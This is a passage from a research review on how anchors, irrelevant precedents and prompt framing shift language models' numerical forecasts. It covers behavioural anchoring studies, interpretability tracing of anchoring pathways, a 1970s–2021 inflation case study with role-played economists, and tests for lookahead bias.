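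A better test is to switch reasoning on and off in one model. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, did this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and also compared reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen with their closest non-reasoning counterparts. The test used five anchoring scenarios from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, in which a model estimates a percentage in a management case, either straight away or after comparing that percentage with a given number.

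All seven models' answers moved towards the number, by an average of 16 percentage points (95% interval 11 to 22), and more reasoning did not reduce the shift. The study used only five scenarios, and the two models whose reasoning could be turned off reasoned only briefly when it was on. Claude averaged at most 620 tokens and GPT-5.1 fewer than 120. Even so, Kraishan's evidence against reasoning as a protection from anchors is stronger than SynAnchors' evidence for it. The type of question may matter more than reasoning. SynAnchors' questions are mostly factual, whereas a model cannot look up or remember the right percentage for an invented management case.

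### The same number as noise and as evidence

Measuring a model's selectivity requires both informative and irrelevant numbers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, therefore tested each number twice, once as noise and once as evidence. AnchorBench, a benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues (2026), also separates irrelevant anchors from plausible ones.

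Jhang used 50 factual questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 new. The anchors were the true value times 1.5 and the true value divided by 1.5. In one version of the prompt, Jhang attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the true value was higher or lower. In the other, Jhang attributed the same number to a "reliable reference source". For each version, Jhang used logarithms to calculate an anchoring index for each question, then averaged the results.

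Jhang defines selectivity as the index for the reliable source minus the index for the random number. A model that always adopted the source's number and ignored the random one would score 1. A score of 0 can mean that the model ignored both numbers or followed both equally, so interpreting it requires both indices.

Jhang tested five models, one of them at two reasoning settings, which makes six configurations. The last column of the table gives the share of correct answers among 20 estimates made without an anchor in a preliminary round.

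| Configuration | Index, random number (95% interval) | Index, reliable source (95% interval) | Selectivity | Answers known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.16 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) | 0.46 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) | 0.47 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) | 0.18 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) | −0.03 | 80% |
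| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.04 (−0.94 to 0.98) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) | −0.05 | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.23 to 2.23) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) | −1.32 | 15% |

Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, most likely made some wild guesses rather than consistently copying the random numbers, even though its average index is close to 1. A model that copied every anchor would have an index of 1 on every question, so the interval around its average would be very narrow. Qwen3-8B's interval is wide enough to imply that its index varied between questions with a standard deviation of about 4.4. An index of 4.4 on one question requires two answers that differ by a factor of about 35, when the anchors differ by a factor of only 2.25. There was only one main answer per version, so wild guesses were not averaged out. The model's negative index for the reliable source also suggests guessing, since it's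 hard to see why a model would follow a random number and move away from a trusted one.

The 0.04 estimate for GPT-OSS-120B is no better evidence of resistance, because its interval includes both no pull and nearly full pull.

The results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are much more precise. Both models' answers barely moved toward the random number but moved about halfway toward the number from the reliable source. For a question whose true answer is 100, an index of 0.49 corresponds to answers of about 122 and 82. At the high reasoning setting, Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only configuration whose interval for the random number excluded zero, but its two answers differed by less than 3% on average.

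Higher selectivity is not always better. Jhang's reliable source was wrong every time, and a model that knows the right answer may sensibly ignore the source. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning had a selectivity of about 0 and may have handled these questions best. In forecasting, though, the model can't know the outcome and should usually give a good source some weight.

### The known-answer problem

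If a model can recall a mountain's height, a random number gives it no reason to change its answer. The strong models in Jhang's experiment could recall most of the answers, so their resistance is weak evidence of how they would respond to a random number before a question about the future. Jhang anticipated this problem and, after the preliminary round, dropped the formal significance tests of anchoring for GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini settings. Huang and colleagues had tried to exclude questions that models could answer from memory, but such screening becomes outdated as new models learn more facts.

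*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows that knowledge can make a large difference to anchoring within one model. GPT-OSS-120B's median anchoring index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented commodities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, meaning the model roughly repeated the anchor. Telling the model it was in an anchoring study did not reduce the effect. About 3 to 4% of its answers about invented quantities were many orders of magnitude above a very small anchor, which is one reason Bose reported medians. Such answers would have distorted averages, as they seem to have done for Qwen3-8B.

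Bose points out that an index near 1 on invented quantities may reflect rational use of the anchor, the only information in the prompt, rather than a bias. Most forecasts fall between these two cases. A model asked about the new ferry route has a good deal of information about ferries and island economies, but not about whether this route will close. People with similarly partial information typically have an index of about 0.5. Bose suggests testing models on questions they have different amounts of information about, but has not yet done so.

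Jhang's results give a little information about the middle of the range. Suppose Claude Sonnet 5.5 knew 70% of the answers. If it had kept all of them, its average index for the reliable source would have been at most 0.3, even if it had adopted the source's number on every other question. The actual index was 0.49, so it must have moved away from some answers it knew. Knowing an answer therefore did not always stop the model from changing it, so the low index for the random number probably reflects some real discounting of random numbers.

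The random number could still have had a substantial effect on the questions the model could not answer. If it had no effect on the 70% the model knew, the upper end of the interval, 0.10, allows an average index of about 0.33 on the rest. With anchors of 10% and 90%, an index of 0.33 would shift a forecast by 26 points. These limits are rough because the 70% figure comes from just ten preliminary questions.

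A model's confidence may affect its resistance to anchors more than its knowledge does. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (2026) found that confidently wrong models resisted anchors as well as accurate ones did, and that high anchors had more effect than low ones. If this carries over to forecasting, a model that is confident about an election would resist a random number even if its forecast was wrong, while a model that is unsure about the ferry route would be easier to influence. A direct test would put the same percentage before each of a set of questions that resolve after the model's training ends, describing it once as random output and once as a reliable estimate.

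### Numbers that belong in the answer

Jhang also tested the opposite error, neglecting a number that should affect the answer. Each scenario gave the base rate of a condition (1%, 10% or 30%) and the accuracy of a test for it. The model had to estimate the probability that a person who tested positive had the condition. The known-answer problem does not arise here, because Jhang wrote the scenarios for the experiment and the model could calculate each answer from the prompt.

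If a condition has a base rate of 10%, and a test detects 90% of true cases but also gives a false positive for 10% of people without the condition, a positive result means a 50% chance of having it. Of 1,000 people, 100 have the condition and 90 of them test positive, as do 90 of the other 900. With a base rate of 1%, the chance is only 8.3%, and with 30% it is 79.4%. People often give an answer close to the test's 90% detection rate instead.

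When the six configurations gave a single estimate, Qwen3-8B had the largest average error, at 0.02 percentage points. Jhang also measured how strongly the answers responded to the base rate, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following Bayes' rule, the formula behind the calculation above. Every configuration scored between 1.000 and 1.002. Whether the prompt used percentages or counts out of 10,000 people made almost no difference.

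The same small model that gave erratic answers to factual questions handled base rates almost perfectly. The base-rate problems are exercises in arithmetic because they supply only the numbers needed for the answer. A forecaster usually has to find the base rate and decide which other numbers to ignore.

Jhang's later exploratory tests put the numbers into short stories instead of tables, and some models did far worse. On eight stories, Qwen3-8B's answers on the percentage scale were wrong by an average of 33 points, and 14 of 32 answers matched a percentage in the story. GPT-OSS-120B's average error stayed below half a point. Jhang cautions that a match doesn't prove the model copied the figure. Still, a small model given a precedent containing several percentages might return one of them as its forecast, even if it can apply Bayes' rule to numbers in a table.

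### Why a story is different from a number

Most of these experiments test estimates of facts using numerical anchors, so they are only indirect evidence of how a historical precedent affects forecasts. The anchoring index divides the difference in answers by the difference between two anchors on the same scale as the answer. A precedent such as a shipwreck has no value on a probability scale, so an experimenter can report only how many percentage points the forecast moved.

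The expected direction of the shift is also less clear for a precedent than for a number. A number above the model's own estimate should raise the answer if it has any effect, whereas a story about a disaster could move the ferry forecast either way, as the refund experiment by Yao and colleagues suggested. Unlike a number from a slot machine, a story can also suggest causes, such as overconfidence or poor planning, that the model then checks for in the present case.

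Jhang told the models that the irrelevant number was random, but historical examples rarely come with such a warning. They usually appear in a text whose author seems to think they matter, so a model may treat them as relevant. In that respect, a precedent is more like Jhang's reliable source, which moved GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about halfway, than like the random number, which hardly moved them.

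Stories often contain numbers too. The Titanic paragraph mentions 1912 and 1,500 deaths, and an account of a failed company might say its shares fell by 90%. If a forecast rises after such an account, either the failure or the 90% could have caused the increase. An experimenter can separate the two by adding one version of the story without numbers and another with the same events but different numbers.

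## How context moves the answer inside the model

### From the prompt to a number

A precedent can change a forecast only by changing the probabilities of the tokens that make up the number. *Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) points out that GPT-4o writes 0.1875 as four tokens ("0", ".", "187" and "5"). Before writing each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. It then converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, which raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Adding 1 to one token's logit therefore multiplies its odds against any other token by e.

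Earlier text affects the model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens, through attention. A language model processes its prompt in a stack of layers, each containing components called attention heads. A head gives each earlier token a weight and adds information from the heavily weighted ones to the position the model is working on. After the last layer, the position just before the answer holds a mixture of information from the whole prompt, and the model calculates the logits from that mixture. If the prompt includes a paragraph about the Titanic, some of the mixture may come from it.

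The same increase in an answer's logit can raise its probability a lot or a little. Suppose a model can give only three forecasts for the ferry route, and an irrelevant paragraph adds 1 to the logit of "30%". The table shows each answer's probability for a model with a flat distribution, where all three answers have similar probabilities, and for one with a peaked distribution, where one answer is much more likely than the others.

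| Possible answer | Flat, before | Flat, after | Peaked, before | Peaked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Average forecast | 20% | 23.4% | 20% | 20.3% |

The average moves by 3.4 points in the flat case and 0.3 in the peaked one. If the model always gives its most likely answer, that answer jumps from 20% to 30% in the flat case and doesn't change in the peaked one. Changing the top answer takes a push of 0.29 in the flat case and 3.87 in the peaked one.

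"Flat" and "peaked" describe the spread of the model's possible answers, not the probability of the event. A model that always answers 50% when asked about a coin toss has a peaked distribution.

### Words that gain probability by appearing

Simple repetition is one source of such a push. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 XL and four Llama models gave higher logits to any token that had already appeared in the prompt, even a random one, an effect they call contextual entrainment. For example, putting the single word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made "Promotion" a more likely answer. Random tokens like this typically started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, so most remained unlikely even when their probability rose by a factor of 10 to 100. But a number in a story about a failed company may already be a plausible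 forecast, and then a much smaller increase could matter.

A true fact about something else can have a stronger effect. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence is close to an unrelated precedent because it is true but gives no evidence about China. In 76% of 2,280 test cases, the model scored the right answer above the wrong one without the extra fact, and adding the fact reduced that lead by at least 0.5 logits. The average reduction in those cases was 3.86 logits, almost exactly enough to overturn the peaked distribution in the table.

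The extra fact can also raise the right answer's score. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the question is the capital of Germany. Adding "The capital of France is Paris" raises the score (logit) of "Berlin" by 1.8, presumably because it makes clear that the answer should be a city, while adding "Computers are useful" lowers it by 1.1. This doesn't contradict Zheng and Shi, because they measured the gap between the right and wrong answers, and a parallel fact can raise both scores while narrowing that gap.

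Larger models seem to copy the prompt less but pick up more of its topic. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, compared models of different sizes in four families. In the larger ones, an opinion in the prompt gave a smaller boost to the same sentence as a reply, but a bigger boost to opinion statements that were not in the prompt. If this carries over to precedents, a large model might not repeat the Titanic's 1,500 deaths but might still write more about disasters when it discusses the ferry. Training a model to follow instructions reduced the damage from irrelevant facts but did not eliminate it. After a parallel fact, accuracy fell from 79% to 45% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 79% to 73% in the instruction-tuned version.

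### Confidence and resistance to anchors

The arithmetic above predicts that irrelevant numbers will sway confident models less. Owusu and Feldman tested this in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* with 50 factual questions. One question was how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, posed either alone or after the remark that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or on 79. The researchers calculated the probability of each of nine candidate answers (64, 67, 70, 72, 74, 76, 77, 78 and 79) rather than letting the models write freely.

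Owusu and Feldman used three versions each of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and a Qwen model with 7 billion. The base version was trained only to predict text, the second was trained further to follow instructions, and the third was trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They defined certainty as the probability of the model's most likely candidate without the slot machine, and measured the anchor's effect as the share of probability that moved between candidates. In the ferry table, that share is 24% for the flat distribution and 3% for the peaked one.

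A rise of one standard deviation in the model's certainty was associated with a fall of about 4 percentage points in the share of forecasts that moved. Once the analysis included certainty, the size of the model's original error made no detectable difference to whether a forecast moved.

High anchors pulled answers more strongly than low anchors did, and the difference was largest at medium certainty. The direction of the shift was also less consistent with low anchors. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the average answer moved towards the high anchor on 86% of the questions but towards the low anchor on only half, as it would by chance.

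Certainty hardly predicted resistance across the two base models combined, but it was a much stronger predictor in the versions with further training. However, the link was clear within the Llama base model alone and weaker in the Qwen one. The two base models may express confidence on different scales, which would hide the link when their results are combined.

Owusu and Feldman measured certainty but did not change it, so something else, such as the kind of question, could explain the link. Even if certainty is the cause, confident models may give the anchor as much weight as uncertain ones do. Softmax alone could produce the pattern, because the same push moves less probability in a peaked distribution, as in the ferry table. If so, a big enough push would still overturn a confident answer.

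A document that claims to answer the question can push the model toward that answer. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed five models a sentence with a wrong answer to a factual question, such as who directed a certain film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. Four of the five models followed it almost as often for famous subjects, where they should be most certain, as for obscure ones. All five followed it less often for famous subjects only when they had given their own answer before seeing it. In that setup, Llama 4 Maverick, for example, gave way on 85% of the obscure questions and 54% of the famous ones. A historical precedent falls between such a sentence and a slot machine, since it doesn't state the answer but seems more relevant than the slot machine.

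A model's confidence is a useful warning sign only when measured before adding the precedent. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models gave the same partial reasoning a higher confidence score, on average, when the prompt contained extra context. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that misleading context could turn correct answers into wrong ones that the models gave with high certainty.

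### Tracing the anchor through the layers

These experiments measure the output, so they can't show which parts of a model carry the anchor's influence. *Anchors in the Machine* tested six small models with every combination of four parts of the prompt present or absent. It compared the probabilities of the answers to calculate how much the anchor contributed to each answer. This method can attribute the shift to the anchor, but it can't show where in the model the shift arises.

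Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, examined the internals of base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They turned 100 factual questions into multiple-choice items with nine options and put a remark about a slot machine before each one. The remark contained a number, the anchor, which a string of Xs replaced in a control version. In all four models, the anchor reduced the correct option's lead over the anchor's option.

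The researchers then scored the connections between components by how much each seemed to contribute to this reduction. To check the scores, they kept the control run's signals in the highest-scoring connections and used the anchored run's signals in all the others. If the correct option kept its lead, the selected connections accounted for the anchor's effect. On a scale where 1 is the best possible recovery, the best method for scoring connections reached 0.92 to 0.97, while methods that scored whole components reached 0.36 to 0.71. The anchor's influence therefore seems to depend more on the connections between components than on a few biased components.

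Within each model, about two-thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for low and high anchors, and a set found with one kind of anchor worked well for the other. Sets transferred less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. For low anchors in base Qwen, recovery with the top 5% of connections fell from 0.92 with the model's own set to 0.29 with the tuned model's set. A developer who blocked the connections that carry the anchor's effect would have to check that the fix still worked after further training.

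Huang and colleagues also looked for where in the model the effect occurs, using the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and ten SynAnchors questions on which anchors had changed its answers. They disrupted the model's processing of the prompt, then restored its internal state at one token and one layer at a time to see which states brought back the original answer. The states at the anchor's tokens mattered only in the layers before the middle of the model's 32, and the researchers conclude from this that anchoring is shallow.

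The later study supports this for Llama, where most of the relevant connections started in earlier layers, but in Qwen they started in the middle and later layers. So "shallow" may describe only one family of models. The influence may also last beyond the model's halfway point, because by then attention may have copied the information to other positions, where a test of the anchor's own tokens would miss it. Kukreja and colleagues found signs of this with irrelevant sentences. Stopping the middle layers' attention heads from drawing directly on the irrelevant text at the answer position barely helped, but replacing those heads' output with what they produced without the text recovered 41% to 90% of the correct answer's lost score.

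That replacement also removed much of the benefit of helpful context. Blocking only about ten selected heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text worked better, recovering 57% of the lost accuracy while largely preserving that benefit. Those heads were mostly different from the ones that retrieve useful facts, so a model may be able to ignore irrelevant material and still use evidence.

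None of these tracing methods applies directly to a historical precedent placed before a forecasting question. Owusu and colleagues needed a known correct answer and an anchor that was one of the answer options. A question about next year has no known answer yet, and a precedent such as a shipwreck is not one of the percentages the model could give as its forecast.

### The order and labels of past cases

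Liu and colleagues had a model predict an unknown number from past cases in the prompt, a task closer to forecasting. They generated artificial data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little noise. GPT-4o-mini saw 10, 20 or 500 examples, all of them relevant, and predicted the outcome for 1,000 new cases. The researchers changed only how the data was presented, which should not have affected the predictions.

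In one setting with ten examples, renaming the variables from "X0" and "X1" to "First_Variable" and "Second_Variable" changed the average prediction error by 82%, and reversing the order of the examples raised the error from 0.87 to 1.48, a 69% increase. Other changes had much smaller effects, some below 1%. These percentages measure changes in the average error, not in the predictions themselves. Repeating identical prompts showed that randomness couldn't explain most of the changes.

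Telling the model that the examples were in no particular order reduced the effect of reversing them from 69% to 44% with ten examples, but increased it from 2% to 6% with 500. A forecaster who weights cases by similarity, as Gilboa and colleagues propose, would give the same answer in either order.

Liu and colleagues looked for a cause by measuring attention in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o-mini's internal workings. The examples at the beginning and end of the list received more attention than those in the middle, as did the first and last variables within each example. The researchers consider this a plausible partial explanation. It could explain the effect of reordering, but it doesn't easily explain the 82% effect of renaming the variables, which leaves them in the same places. The researchers also didn't test whether changing the attention would change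 the predictions, and the largest effect in Llama was only about 10%. If position does matter in this way, a precedent at the start or end of a long prompt could influence a forecast more than the same precedent in the middle.

### Whether such biases are unavoidable

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that no model of the current kind can be free of these effects. They make three assumptions:

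- Attention weights are never negative, and at least one earlier token receives a positive weight.
- A token can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones.
- The output depends on both the content of the tokens and their positions.

They derive three theorems from these assumptions. The first is that changing the order of some inputs will change the output. It follows almost immediately from the third assumption, but doesn't show that the change is large or occurs in forecasts.

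The second theorem states that an estimate must carry some information about an anchor that comes before the question, on the grounds that attention always passes some of the anchor's signal forward. But later layers could cancel that signal. Even if some remains, the theorem shows only that the estimate depends on the anchor. It would hold if the answer moved away from the anchor or changed by a millionth of a point, whereas Wu and colleagues' definition of anchoring requires movement towards the anchor.

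They also roughly estimate the minimum influence at 3.2 nats (a unit of information) for a typical model with 32 layers. A choice among nine answers, as in the Gandhi question, can carry at most ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, so 3.2 nats can't be a general minimum. In practice the influence can be close to zero. In Jhang's experiment, random numbers had almost no measurable effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

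The third theorem concerns how much computation it takes to remove order effects by averaging the model's answers over every possible order of the inputs. Five precedents have 120 orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. A random sample of orders gives an approximate answer with far less computation. But averaging removes only the effect of order, so an irrelevant precedent can still affect the forecast because it is present in every version of the prompt.

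Wu and colleagues tested 12 old models, including GPT-4, Claude-3 and Gemini-1.5. Anchors had a stronger effect near the beginning of an eight-sentence text than near the end. This fits their theory that earlier tokens have more influence because more later tokens can draw on them. It fits less well with the extra attention that Liu and colleagues found at the end of a list. Anchoring was common in the models tested, with rates of 38% to 51% in the six for which the paper lists results, but it may not persist in newer ones.

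### What low confidence could mean for forecasts

Models are probably often least confident on questions about the future, so their resistance to anchors on known facts may not carry over to forecasts. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured confidence on questions with unknown outcomes. If several percentages seem about equally suitable, even a small influence from a precedent could determine which one the model gives.

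The small variation in Fezzi's cancer-trial forecasts weakens the inference. Forecasts drawn from very flat distributions should vary a lot between runs, but these typically varied by only about 2 percentage points. A model can produce nearly the same percentage on every run even when that percentage expresses great uncertainty about the event. Researchers could test the confidence explanation by running each question many times without a precedent, then checking whether the forecasts that vary most are also the ones a precedent moves most.

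However, a model can give steady answers and still be influenced by the precedent. Many current models write out their reasoning before the forecast, and each sentence becomes part of the context for the next. This reasoning may make one answer almost certain before the model gives a number. If the Titanic paragraph led the model to write mostly about accidents in every run, its forecasts could be consistent but too high.

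## The 1970s as a precedent for the 2021 inflation surge

### What forecasters missed

The 1970s were a relevant precedent that could have improved forecasts of inflation in 2021. US consumer prices rose by about 7% between December 2020 and December 2021, far more than most forecasters expected. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, argues that forecasters gave too much weight to decades of low, stable inflation and too little to the 1970s, when oil shocks pushed prices up for years.

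| Source of the forecast | Average inflation in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Actual outcome | 6.93% |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 3.89% |
| Congressional Budget Office | 2.65% |
| Simple statistical model, all data since 1960 | 3.52% |
| Average of five machine-learning models | 3.00% |
| Same simple model, re-estimated on 1973–80 | 6.19% |
| Same simple model plus its errors from 1978 | 6.83% |
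| Same simple model, months weighted by oil prices | 7.82% |

The first two forecasts in the table look better than they were. The survey's 3.89% averages four rounds, the last in November, when most of the year's inflation figures were already out. Its median forecast in February was only 2.48%. The Congressional Budget Office forecast 1.9% in February and 3.4% in July. The statistical models, by contrast, used no data from after December 2020.

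### How the models used the 1970s

The simple model forecasts each month's inflation as a constant plus a fraction of the previous month's, with an extra adjustment in the first month only. Using all the data since 1960, Stevanović estimated the constant at 0.49 and the fraction at 0.86. With these values, the monthly forecasts move towards 0.49 / (1 − 0.86), or 3.5%, wherever they start. With data from 1973–80 alone, the constant is 0.83 and the fraction 0.90, so the forecasts move towards 8.3%. They average 6.19% over 2021 because they rise gradually.

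The most accurate method for the year as a whole was an intercept correction, which adds a model's past errors to its new forecast. Stevanović estimated the model on data up to January 1978, had it forecast the next twelve months, and recorded the error in each forecast. Adding these errors to the 2021 forecasts, month by month, raised the average forecast by 3.3 points to 6.83%.

A third method keeps all the data but gives more weight to months in which oil prices were rising about as fast as in December 2020. This resembles the formula of Gilboa and colleagues, which weights past cases by similarity.

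The intercept correction was much less accurate for individual months. It gave 4.65% for October, when inflation ran at an annual rate of 11.51%, and 8.28% for August, when the rate was 3.41%. Its average monthly error was 2.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the unadjusted model and 2.1 for the model re-estimated on 1973–80. Stevanović defends the focus on the annual average on the grounds that policymakers in early 2021 needed to know whether inflation would be high that year. All three methods predicted this better than the unadjusted model did.

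### The signals available in December 2020

Stevanović gives three reasons why a forecaster at the time could have chosen the 1970s as a precedent. Supply chains were under severe pressure, oil prices were rising about as fast as at the start of the 1973 oil embargo, and the government and the Federal Reserve were stimulating the economy heavily.

The measure of supply-chain pressure is the weakest of these. Stevanović puts the Global Supply Chain Pressure Index at 4.0 standard deviations above its average in December 2020, but the New York Fed (2022) first presented it in January 2022, so nobody could have used it in 2020. Its data also begin in 1997, so it can't show how the two periods compare. The figure itself looks wrong too, since Investment Wiki's *Supply Chain*, which reproduces the monthly values, lists 1.68 for December 2020. A later post on the New York Fed's *Global Supply Chain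 Pressure Index* puts the peak at 4.3, at the end of 2021.

Forecasters had other evidence of supply problems. On January 4, 2021, *Global factory growth ends 2020 close to decade-highs, but supply worsens* (Williamson, 2021) reported that manufacturers were facing delays rarely seen in the previous two decades, and that these delays were pushing up prices. This supports the comparison with the 1970s, though less strongly than a reading of 4.0 would.

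The oil signal depends on how oil prices are measured. Stevanović used the growth rate of the oil price because its level at the end of 2020 was moderate. Prices were recovering from a collapse in spring 2020, so fast growth didn't mean the same thing as it did in 1973. When Stevanović applied the oil weighting to core inflation, which excludes food and energy, it gave 2.21% for 2021, while the actual figure was 5.34%. The model re-estimated on 1973–80 gave 5.31%.

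### Economists with different memories

Stevanović then tested whether a memory of the 1970s would also raise a language model's forecast. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o each forecast monthly inflation for 2021 in three roles. The experienced economist had worked since the early 1970s and remembered the oil embargo, the high inflation that followed and the Federal Reserve's campaign to end it. The young economist had started work in the mid-2000s and knew the 1970s only from textbooks. The neutral economist had no stated background. All three roles came with the same economic data and a statement that the economist knew nothing about later events.

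The experiment simulated January, April, July and October 2021, using the data available at each date. Each model made five forecasts per role and date, for a total of 120. The experiment directly tests how a relevant precedent in a prompt affects a forecast, but the models had probably learned the real outcome in training.

The experienced role produced higher forecasts than the young one at every date. In January the gap was 1.56 points for Claude and 1.35 for ChatGPT. The table combines the two models for three of the dates, and its last column shows the gap for only the months the models still had to forecast.

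| Date | Experienced | Young | Gap, whole year | Gap, remaining months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.87% | 2.42% | 1.45 points | 1.45 points |
| April | 5.33% | 3.63% | 1.70 points | 2.27 points |
| October | 6.08% | 5.70% | 0.38 points | 1.53 points |

The fall from 1.70 to 0.38 points is mostly arithmetic, though Stevanović takes it as a sign that the young economist was learning from the new data. By October, both roles' annual averages included the same nine months of actual inflation, so they could differ only in the last three. For those months, the experienced forecasts averaged 5.5% and the young ones 4.0%, a gap slightly larger than the one in January. The two roles' forecasts did move closer together after April, but after nine months of surprises they were still no closer than in January.

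The young role's January forecast of 2.42% was almost the same as the professional forecasters' 2.48% in February. The experienced role's forecast of 3.87% was more accurate, but it was still less than a third of the way from the professionals' forecast to the actual 6.93%.

The neutral forecasts fell between the other two at every date, so remembering the 1970s seems to have raised the forecasts, and a career in calmer times seems to have lowered them.

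The prompts contained more than precedents, however. The experienced economist's prompt described a view, shaped by the 1970s, of how supply shocks, loose monetary policy and expectations interact. The young economist's prompt described a baseline view anchored to low, stable inflation. A model could produce much of the gap by following these descriptions, without comparing 2021 with any earlier period. A cleaner test would give the models a plain account of the 1970s without assigning them a role. The experiment also had no unrelated precedent, so it can't measure whether models respond more to relevant precedents than to unrelated ones.

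### Whether leaked knowledge cancels out

A forecast has lookahead bias if it draws on information from after the date on which the forecaster is supposed to be standing. Language models are prone to this when they "forecast" the past, because their training data include what happened next. Stevanović accepts that the individual forecasts are contaminated but assumes that the contamination is the same for every role. The observed gap is:

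observed gap = true gap + (leak in the experienced role − leak in the young role)

If knowledge of the outcome adds 1 point to the forecast in both roles, it doesn't affect the gap between them. If it adds 1 point in the experienced role and only 0.3 in the young role, it accounts for 0.7 points of the 1.45-point gap in January.

It is a strong assumption that the model's knowledge of 2021 leaks equally into its forecasts under both prompts. Many articles about the 2021 surge compare it with the oil embargo and inflation of the 1970s, so a prompt that mentions those events may bring out more of what the model learned about 2021. The young role could have the opposite effect, because a model playing someone who expects low inflation may draw on less of that knowledge. Both effects would make the gap too large.

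Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give further grounds for doubt. They asked GPT-4o for past values of US inflation, unemployment, economic growth and bond yields. For dates before its training data ended, its average errors were at most 0.15 percentage points. They then told it to ignore everything after 2010 while judging whether quarterly growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those afterwards, so the instruction had no visible effect. For quarters after its training data ended, its accuracy was 40%. They also point out that different prompts may reach different parts of what a model has memorised, which Stevanović's assumption rules out.

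Stevanović offers three replies to this objection. The first is that the events in the experienced prompt all appear in textbooks written before 2021. This is fair but doesn't show that the model drew on those textbooks instead of later articles. The second is that the gap narrowed over the year although the leaked knowledge stayed the same, but the narrowing was largely arithmetic, which greatly weakens this reply. The third is that the neutral role's results fell between the other two, but this could happen whether the other two prompts changed the model's reasoning or its access to the outcome.

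The models don't appear to have simply recited the answer. Inflation averaged 10.0% over the last three months of 2021, while even the experienced role forecast 5.5%. But Lopez-Lira and colleagues caution that a poor forecast does not prove that a model lacks the answer, since it may be imitating what an economist would have written at the time. The gap probably reflects some influence from the precedent, but the experiment can't show how much.

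### Changing the date on the same data

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, devised a way to detect such leaks without knowing what a model has memorised. They gave the model the Federal Reserve's interest rate, economic growth and inflation for a particular quarter, and asked it to forecast one of these figures a year ahead. One version of the prompt had the real date, such as May 15, 2005, and the other had the same figures dated February 15, 2030. A model that used only the figures and general economic knowledge should give the same range of forecasts for both.

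In the first test, the prompt told the model not to use any knowledge from the three years before the real date or from after it. A difference between the two versions suggests that the model ignored this restriction, which points to lookahead bias. In the second test, the model could use everything up to the real date. Here, a difference may also come from context bias. The model has read a lot about 2005, including policy debates and news reports, but it will have no such background for a new forecast after its training ends. Its performance on past dates would therefore overstate its future performance, even if it never used later information.

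Eliseev and Seleznev of the Bank of Russia tested Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025. For each date they drew 100 forecasts with the real date and 100 with the fake one. All three models failed both tests on all three economic variables. The differences were especially large around the 2007–09 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

In November 2008, for example, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. Given the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts. With the date set to 2030, they put more emphasis on the risk of inflation. Kimi-K2 often mentioned the financial stress and interest-rate cuts that preceded November 2008, which broke the restriction but did not use later information. Qwen3 showed lookahead bias more clearly in the second test, where its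 forecast from August 2008 cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

Leaks were rarely this obvious in the explanations. DeepSeek's reasons for expecting a recession in November 2008 looked like sound inferences from the figures, and only the comparison with the fake date made them suspect.

The tests assume that the date itself should not affect the forecasts. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev compared different future dates. They found some differences, including a seasonal pattern in Qwen3's growth forecasts, but these were generally smaller than the differences between real and fake dates. All three models were open-weight and answered without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to Claude or ChatGPT.

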